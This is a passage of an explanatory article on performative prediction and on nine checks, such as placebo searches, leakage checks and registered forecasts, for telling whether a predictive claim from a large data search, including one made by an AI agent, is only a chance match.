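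Earthquakes also follow stable physical laws, but they are very hard to predict because scientists cannot measure the stress along most of a fault, and a particular fault may go centuries between large earthquakes. Stable laws help with prediction only if people can also observe the forces involved and collect enough cases.

Forecasts of wars and crimes predict the behaviour of people, who can react to the forecasts. A hurricane forecast doesn't affect the storm, but people may move out of the storm's way, so a forecast of deaths could prove wrong because people believed it.

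### When a prediction changes its outcome

A prediction can cause the event it describes. If a respected institute announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. A public forecast of war could lead a neighbouring country to mobilize, which would make war more likely.

A prediction can also lead people to prevent the event. Suppose the detector in the opening example raises its 90 true alarms and diplomats then prevent half of those conflicts. Only 45 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 4%, will then be recorded as correct, so the detector will look half as accurate as it was. If its developers retrain it on that record, it will underestimate the danger that the warning signs indicate.

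This is a good reason to be cautious when judging a warning system that people act on, but it cannot explain most of the poor results for conflict. Many of those results come from backtests, whose forecasts nobody could have acted on. Hegre and colleagues also consider it more realistic to use conflict forecasts to reduce the effects of violence than to prevent it.

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the name performative prediction to cases in which a forecast influences its own target, and worked out what happens when a model is retrained again and again. A simple version shows the main result. Suppose a district would have 60 burglaries a month without patrols, and the police patrol in proportion to the forecast p, so that the actual number is

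y = 60 − 0.5p

A forecast of 60 burglaries in a month might lead police to add enough patrols to cut the number to 30. If they use 30 as the next forecast, they patrol less and burglaries rise to 45. Repeating this each month gives 37.5, then 41.25, and the numbers settle at 40, where the forecast and the outcome agree. If each additional predicted burglary prevented more than one real one, the forecasts would swing more and more widely instead. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that a repeatedly retrained model settles down if outcomes respond weakly enough to its forecasts.

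The stable forecast of 40 burglaries is accurate only as long as the police keep responding to it. If an official concludes that 40 is the district's natural level and moves the patrols elsewhere, burglaries will soon rise to 60.

Finally, a prediction can appear to come true without affecting the event. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of drug dealing, which the police record only when they are there to see it. Past records show 60 cases in one district and 40 in the other, so the department sends 60% of its patrols to the first. The patrols find drug dealing in proportion to their numbers, so the new records again split 60 to 40 and seem to confirm a difference that does not exist.

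Ensign, Friedler and colleagues showed in 2018 that the result can be worse if the districts really do differ, because even a small difference can eventually draw nearly all patrols to one district when patrols follow the accumulated records. They proposed giving each record less weight the more heavily police patrolled the area. In the example, dividing the 60 and 40 cases by each district's share of patrols gives equal rates. In an earlier simulation, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published method to drug records from Oakland, California. The method would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although health survey estimates suggested that drug use was about equally common in both groups.

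This loop is weaker for burglary and robbery because victims often report them whether or not a patrol is nearby. Deterrence is the bigger problem for these crimes, as it was in Plainfield.

A randomized trial can separate the accuracy of a prediction from the effect of acting on it. In a Los Angeles trial published in 2015, officers received a map each day from either PredPol's method or the department's crime analysts, chosen at random. Patrols guided by the method reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those guided by the analysts had no significant effect. PredPol's founders were among the researchers, so an independent repeat would be more convincing, but this design can measure the effect of acting on predictions, which the Plainfield data cannot. Researchers cannot randomly assign wars to countries, but an aid agency without enough help for several equally threatened districts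 at once could choose at random which receives it first.

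## How can one test whether a predictive claim is an artefact of scale?

A predictive claim is an artefact of scale if the size of the search produced it, and one cannot tell this from a past score alone. Nine checks, listed roughly in order of effort, can expose most false claims. The first eight take between a few minutes and a few weeks. The ninth, recording predictions before the events happen, is the only one that can confirm a claim, but it can take decades if the events are rare.

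Suppose an AI agent has scanned 200,000 public data series for a region of eight countries over 20 years. It reports that an index of cooking-oil prices was high in the month before 11 of the last 12 outbreaks of mass unrest. "High" means above the index's 20-year median, so the index was high in 120 of the 240 months. The outbreaks came in five waves, of four, three, two, two and one, as unrest spread between neighbouring countries. No two outbreaks began in the same month, and the only one that did not follow a month with a high index was the one that occurred alone.

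### 1. Ask for the full count of trials

An unrelated series that is high half the time behaves like a coin tossed once per outbreak. Of the 4,096 possible results of 12 tosses, one is all heads and 12 have a single tail, so the chance of at least 11 heads is 13/4096, or about 0.3%. Such a record would be impressive for an index chosen in advance, but among 200,000 unrelated series, about 635 would do at least as well by chance, and about 49 would be high before all 12 outbreaks. The index would need a perfect record over 22 outbreaks before the chance of any unrelated series matching it fell below 5%.

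The real number of trials is probably larger. If the agent also tried four time lags and three definitions of "high", it had up to 2.4 million combinations to choose from. The measure of success is another choice, and *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be nearly 100% accurate, because few posts do. On the same data, a model that predicts the number of re-posts has an R² of only about 0.35.

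Some papers report a number of trials that is not the number of strategies the researchers tried. In Zhang's audit of trading papers, 23 papers gave a number of trials, but in 13 of them the researchers had counted reruns of one set-up with different random starting values. Those reruns show only how much one result varies.

If the agent kept a log, this check takes only an email. It shows how many chance matches to expect, a number that the standard corrections for false discovery can then use. It cannot identify a real predictor among the 635, and it does not detect shared seasonal patterns, leakage or changes in the data source.

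### 2. Find the best simple rule

Unrest tends to follow unrest, so a simple rule is to expect an outbreak whenever the region has had one in the past 12 months. This rule catches seven of the 12 outbreaks, missing only the first in each wave, and is on alert for about 70 months, compared with 120 for the index. Adding 50 alert months at random would raise the rule's expected total to about 8.5 outbreaks. The index therefore catches five more outbreaks than expected from a coin toss, but only two or three more than expected from this rule with the same number of alert months.

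The baseline can also be a forecast based on the season, the long-term trend or a single well-known predictor. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, which exaggerates its advantage. The comparison takes an afternoon and exposes an index that only repeats what people already know, but an index that matches the outcome by chance can also beat a good baseline.

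### 3. Count events, not rows

The agent could also report a tiny p-value from 1,920 country-months of data, although the region had only 12 outbreaks. Even those 12 are not independent if the outbreaks in a wave share a cause. Prices often stay high or low for a year or more, so suppose that an unrelated series is either high or low throughout each of the five waves. It will be high in at least 11 of the 12 outbreaks if it is high in all five waves, or in all except the wave with a single outbreak. Those are two of 32 equally likely results, so about 12,500 of the 200,000 series would pass by chance, compared with 635 if the outbreaks were independent.

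Most public series fall between these two cases, since some change from month to month and others drift for years. Counting events takes an hour or two, but deciding which outbreaks belong to the same wave takes judgement, and an analyst should decide before looking at the index. The analyst can use the count to see how little evidence there is, but cannot tell from it whether the link is real.

### 4. Repeat the search on placebo targets

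A placebo test repeats the whole search on a target that the data cannot predict. Here, the analyst could shift all 12 outbreak dates by the same number of years, wrapping any that pass the end of the record around to the beginning. This keeps each outbreak in its calendar month and keeps the waves together. The agent then searches all 200,000 series again, and the analyst counts how many score at least 11 out of 12.

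Suppose 2,300 series pass with the real dates, and between 900 and 4,100 pass with the placebo dates. The real count is then within the range that meaningless dates produce. If 10,000 had passed with the real dates and an average of 2,500 with the placebos, about a quarter of the 10,000 matches would be false, and the list would be worth investigating.

The placebo needs to resemble the real target. *The Impact of Nature Experience on Willingness to Support Conservation*, which compared many pairs of yearly series, tested its search on random numbers and found three false links in 1,838 comparisons. That is only partly reassuring, because independent random numbers have no trend and don't depend on the previous year's value, although the study also required each link to appear in the year-to-year changes. *Global impacts of the 1980s regime shift*, which looked for abrupt changes in environmental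 records, used a harder placebo made of artificial series with a steady trend and as much autocorrelation as its slowest-moving real series.

Shuffling the outbreak months one by one would be a poor placebo because it breaks up the waves. Shifting the dates keeps the waves intact, but a 20-year record allows only 19 shifts by whole years, so the real dates would have to outperform all 19 to reach the 5% level. Even then the level would be approximate, because neighbouring shifts resemble each other. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) found the same problem in brain recordings, where windows shorter than a few minutes did not allow enough independent shifts.

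Yuan and Shou's time-shift test has a guaranteed error rate but needs at least 19 shifts in each direction. If each shift is a whole year, that means 38 years of data beyond the period under test. They used it to test whether changes in the Earth's orbit were linked to the ends of ice ages, and found a link with the tilt of the Earth's axis but not with the two other orbital features they tested. They had plenty of data because astronomers can calculate the orbit millions of years into the past and future, whereas nobody can calculate future cooking-oil prices.

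Shifting can also make a shared trend look like a real link. If prices rose for 20 years and most of the outbreaks came in the second decade, the real dates would match the index better than most shifted dates, even if prices had nothing to do with unrest. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) warns that two series with simple trends can pass such tests. Yuan and Shou's remedy is to remove the trend, shift what remains and add the trend back. For outbreak dates, it is simpler to draw placebo dates that keep the real number of outbreaks in each five-year period.

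The rerun on placebo dates must repeat every choice that depended on the real dates. If the agent tried five lags and reported the best, it must do the same for each placebo. The agent should also be given every set of dates under neutral labels, because a language model that recognizes a real uprising may choose series based on its training data about that event.

Nineteen placebo reruns take about 19 times as much computing as the original search. They are the best check for chance matches because they need no formula for how the series are related, but they do not catch leakage. A leak is usually tied to the real dates, so it disappears in the placebos and makes the real result look even better.

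### 5. Split by time and leave a gap

The next check is to rebuild the index from the early years and test it on the later ones. Kapoor and Narayanan say that no test data should predate the training data. They also recommend splitting the data in blocks that keep related cases together, so a whole wave of unrest belongs on one side of the split.

The gap between the training and test periods must be at least as long as the forecast window. If the agent predicts outbreaks within six months and training ends in December 2018, the last training case depends on events up to June 2019, so the test should begin in July 2019 or later. The test should also use data as first published. If a language model helped to choose the index, the test should start some time after that model's training ended. Zhang and Stadie, for example, allowed 30 days.

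Holding out a test period takes a few days and exposes overfitting, but it is a weak check here. If the test period contains the last two waves, an unrelated slow-moving index has a 1 in 4 chance of being high in both, so an agent that tests 1,000 such indices will find about 250 apparent successes. The check also misses spurious matches caused by a season or data fault that the training and test periods share.

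### 6. Look for leakage

The cooking-oil index leaks a little future information, because "high" means above the 20-year median, which nobody could have known in the tenth year. The price data could contain a worse leak. If unrest closed the markets and the statistics office later filled the missing months with an average of the months before and after, some of the "earlier" prices would reflect shortages that the unrest had caused.

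To find such leaks, researchers have to establish when each value became available. Kapoor and Narayanan ask them to argue that the test data had no influence on the model, that every predictor is legitimate, and that the test data represent the cases the claim is about. Showing that the predictors are legitimate usually requires knowledge of the subject, and one bad predictor among hundreds is enough to spoil a result. A quick extra check is to delay the index by another month. If it then stops predicting successfully, even though prices change slowly, one explanation is that it contained information from the outbreak itself.

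When an AI agent did the search, its claim may have come from what it read rather than from the data. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving matched agents the same starting information and web pages as the first agent, but none of its measurements or history. If they reach the same result, the first agent did not need its measurements to find it. In audits with two real data sets, the matched agents failed in all 96 attempts, which put the upper limit on their success rate at 4.7%. If a matched agent with no price data also named cooking oil, the index might still work, but the scan of 200,000 series would have added little evidence for it.

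Checking for leakage can take weeks, and agents are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco et al., 2026) tested eight models on 203 life-science tasks at three levels. The agents earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations at the first level, 34.2% at the second and 0.6% at the third. They lost marks when they rejected sound data, and when they recognized a limitation but left it out of their conclusions.

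### 7. Drop one source, region or period at a time

Suppose the index averages prices from three market surveys. If the analyst leaves out the survey from the capital, the index is high before only seven of the 12 outbreaks, close to the six expected by chance. The finding then depends on that survey, and the analyst should check whether its methods changed around the time of the outbreaks.

Each rerun takes minutes if the code is available. The check exposes findings that depend on one place, one source or one unusual year, but it misses any fault that all the sources share. It also leaves even fewer events to test. Without the largest wave, the index has a record of seven out of eight, which an unrelated slow-moving series would match or beat one time in eight. An analyst who drops different sources until the score improves is running more trials.

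### 8. Work out how many alarms would be right

The index was high in 120 months, and an outbreak followed in 11 of them, so about 9% of its alarms were right. An alarm every month would have been right 5% of the time. If the index's true hit rate is 70%, lower than its past record but better than chance, 7% of its alarms would be right.

The calculation takes minutes, but it comes after a clean test because it should use the hit rates and false-alarm rates from that test. It can show that a true claim is of little use, but it cannot detect a false claim, because a chance match with few false alarms in the past will look excellent.

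### 9. Fix the index and record its predictions

The decisive check is to record the exact index, leave it unchanged and test it on later events. The record should state the data source, the value that counts as high, what counts as an outbreak, who will judge that and how the predictions will be scored. An outsider should be able to verify when the record was made. The size of the original search then no longer matters, because a single index is tested on events that could not have influenced its selection.

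The number of events needed depends on how good the index really is. To distinguish a hit rate of 70% from 50%, with a 5% chance of passing a useless index and an 80% chance of passing a good one, the usual approximation is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5

The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate and 0.842 to the 80% power. The test therefore needs 37 new outbreaks, and the index passes if it was high before at least 24 of them. At 12 outbreaks in 20 years, waiting for that many would take about 62 years, or nearly 150 years if only whole waves count as independent events.

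Stronger claims take less time to test. If the index really were high before 92% of outbreaks, as its record suggests, eight new outbreaks would be enough for a test, and the index would need at least seven hits to pass. Waiting for eight outbreaks would still take about 13 years. If the hit rate were 60%, the test would require about 150 outbreaks.

A running score like the one in POPPER, the hypothesis-testing system, lets an analyst check the index after every outbreak without raising the error rate. The score starts at 1. Each hit multiplies it by 1.4 and each miss by 0.6, and the index passes if the score reaches 20. Nine hits in a row at the start are enough, but an index with a true hit rate of 70% typically needs about as many outbreaks as the fixed test.

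The best way to save time is to find more events. Eight similar regions could supply 37 outbreaks in about eight years, if unrest in one does not spread to the others. The analyst could also predict something more frequent, such as monthly protests, although success with protests would not prove that the index predicts mass unrest.

The 50% benchmark holds only if the index continues to be high about half the time, since a steadily rising price index could be high every month and score 100%. The analyst must also register only one index, because about 31 of the 635 chance matches would pass the 37-event test by luck if all were registered. Even if an index passes under these conditions, the link may not last, because people's behaviour or the data source may change.

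### Does a plausible mechanism count as evidence?

An obvious explanation for the cooking-oil index is that expensive food makes people angry. A mechanism like this is good evidence if someone proposed it before the search, but very weak evidence if they proposed it afterwards.

Suppose specialists name 200 promising series in advance, 20 of which really predict unrest. Another 20 real predictors are among the remaining 199,800 series. If a real predictor passes the 11-out-of-12 test 80% of the time, the specialists' list produces 16 real matches and about 0.6 false ones, while the other series produce 16 real matches and about 634 false ones. A series that passes is therefore very likely to be a real predictor if the specialists named it, and otherwise is probably a false match.

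This works only if specialists have some skill. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people's combined judgements predict fairly well which findings in the social and behavioural sciences will hold up when somebody repeats the study. But those judges may rely on sample sizes and reported results as well as on whether the idea makes sense.

Philosophers of science disagree about how much weight to give mechanisms. In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) argue that a causal claim needs evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism that can explain it. They want separate studies to test the mechanism, for example by checking whether an intermediate step occurs. Such studies tend to have different biases from studies of correlation, so agreement between the two is more convincing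 than either alone.

Critics they cite reply that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, even when it feels complete. Plausible reasoning once led doctors to recommend bloodletting and putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. *Persistent reservations against the premedical and medical curriculum* reports that a belief about mechanism alone was the most common reason for adopting medical practices that later studies contradicted. That review covered only failures, so it cannot show how often such beliefs are right.

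In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) searched about 29,000 ratios from company accounts for strong predictors of share returns, without using any theory. They compared the predictors they found with about 200 from published research. After the periods covered by the data used to find them, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mined ones kept 51%. Published predictors explained as a reward for risk did no better than mined ones, and if anything did worse.

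The result counts against both easy answers, because published explanations added very little and a huge search still found predictors that lasted. But it may not apply to the scan for unrest. Company accounts are a sensible place to look for predictors of share returns, whereas most of the 200,000 miscellaneous series probably have nothing to do with riots. The search also had decades of returns from thousands of companies, while the agent had only 12 outbreaks.

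Language models have made after-the-fact explanations almost effortless to produce. The published version of Novy-Marx and Velikov's experiment with mined trading signals produced 380 papers in roughly 12 hours, with four theories for each signal, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. A model could just as easily explain the opposite result for cooking oil by saying that low prices ruin farmers, who then join protests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about explanations that people fit to an AI model's behaviour after seeing it.

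An explanation devised after a correlation is found can still provide some support if it makes a new prediction that could fail. If expensive oil causes unrest, the link should be stronger in countries that import most of their oil and weaker where the government fixes the price. Researchers should record that prediction before checking it. Another simple test is to have the model explain the best matches from the placebo searches as well. If specialists cannot tell those explanations from the one for the real index, the explanation adds no support for the claim.

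A missing mechanism does not refute a prediction, since a predictor need not cause the outcome. But a well-tested mechanism helps people foresee when the link between predictor and outcome will stop holding. The developers of Google Flu Trends knew why people searched for flu, so they could warn that public panic might cause false alerts.

### What can outsiders do when the data or code are secret?

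Outsiders can run the decisive test without seeing the code, because it requires only dated predictions and outcomes. Google never published the search queries behind its flu estimates, but anyone could compare each weekly estimate with the official figure and with the previous week's figure. If a published record includes every alarm, outsiders can also calculate the share that were correct.

A company that wants to keep its predictions private until the events happen can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of predictions. Nobody can realistically work out the predictions from the code, but any later change to the file would produce a different code. The company must also say how many files it has registered. Otherwise it could register 32 files, one for each possible combination of results for five yes-or-no events, and later reveal only the one that was entirely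 correct.

For claims about the past, an independent organization could hold the test data, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, so that competitors submit predictions and never see the outcomes. An outsider could also send the company several sets of outbreak dates, only one of them real, and ask it to run its search on each. This works only if the company cannot recognize the real dates. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can check the trial log and look for leakage.

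If a company refuses all of these, outsiders cannot tell whether its past score is just the best result of a large search. They should give the score little weight, however high it is.

### Do reporting standards work?

Reporting standards make errors easier to find, but there is little direct evidence that they make published predictions more accurate. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, based on a consensus of 19 researchers from several fields. Researchers can use it to design a study, and referees and journals can use it to assess one.

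Kapoor and Narayanan introduced model info sheets, in which a researcher answers 21 questions to justify the claim that a model has no leakage. They applied the sheets to the four civil war papers in which they had found leakage, and concluded that the sheets would have detected every case. This is weak evidence because they already knew what the errors were. A researcher who does not realize that a predictor is a stand-in for the outcome may give a confident wrong answer, and a referee cannot check that answer without the code and data.

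Zhang proposes that trading papers report at least six items: the test period and number of assets, the model and its training cutoff, the trading costs, the number of strategies tried, a result corrected for that number, and a comparison with a benchmark. Most of these would suit any search of open data. A short list is easier to enforce, which matters because authors and paper mills can adapt to requirements that journals do not check rigorously, as Byrne and Stender warn.

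Preregistration addresses choices that a checklist filled in afterwards can miss. Hofman and colleagues designed a two-stage form for predictive models. Before training, researchers record the question, outcome, predictors, test data, measure of success and baselines. Before testing, they record the finished model, any changes to the plan and whether anyone has already used the test data.

Six doctoral students tried the form, with 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one plan, and without them would probably have tried more than one approach and kept the better one. Even after filling in the form, half described steps that reused the test data when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score. The study shows how the form can help and where it can fail, but with six people and no comparison group, it can't show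 how much difference the form makes.

Zhang's audit is a small example of the benefit of registering an analysis plan. The first version of its analysis script selected papers by the wrong criterion, which made the result meaningless because it guaranteed that 100% of them would lack a control for leakage. The script did not match the registered plan, so Zhang corrected it and reported the change. The corrected figure was 98%.

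*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that openness at the time of publication is enough to reveal harmful selective reporting. This may be true when the published material includes every analysis, but it is harder to accept for an automated search, because a user can delete the log of a failed run and leave no sign that the run happened.

The case for registering forecasts is stronger, because a failure becomes visible even if nobody finds its cause. The Center for Open Science ran a competition in which automated systems predicted whether research findings would hold up when somebody repeated the study. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat the Brier score of 0.25 from always answering 50%. The best model from each of the 15 teams beat it in the second round, but only eight of 15 teams did in the third.

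The third round reversed the impression, left by the second, that the problem was nearly solved. It had just 41 findings, compared with 130 in the second, and they came from a different research project. A smaller share held up (46%, compared with 55%), so systems that had learned from earlier rounds may have been too optimistic. Registration made these reversals visible, but several rounds with different material were needed to show how uncertain the systems' skill was.

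The table matches common warning signs with the checks most likely to explain them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One striking match from a huge search | Chance | Full count of trials; placebo targets |
| Both series rise steadily or peak in the same months | Shared trend or season | Simple baseline; placebos that keep trend and season |
| Tiny p-value, thousands of rows, few events | Related rows counted as independent | Count events or waves |
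| Near-perfect score, or success that vanishes with a short extra delay | Leakage | Check when each value became available |
| Strong backtest, poor live results from the start | Overfitting, leakage or revised data | Time split with a gap; first-published data |
| Success depends on one source or region | Local quirk or change of method | Drop one at a time |
| Good live results, then errors in one direction | Drift | Compare recent errors with a baseline's |
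| Most events caught, but most alarms false | Low base rate | Share of alarms that are right |
| Convincing story, no new predictions | Explanation fitted afterwards | Register a further prediction that could fail |
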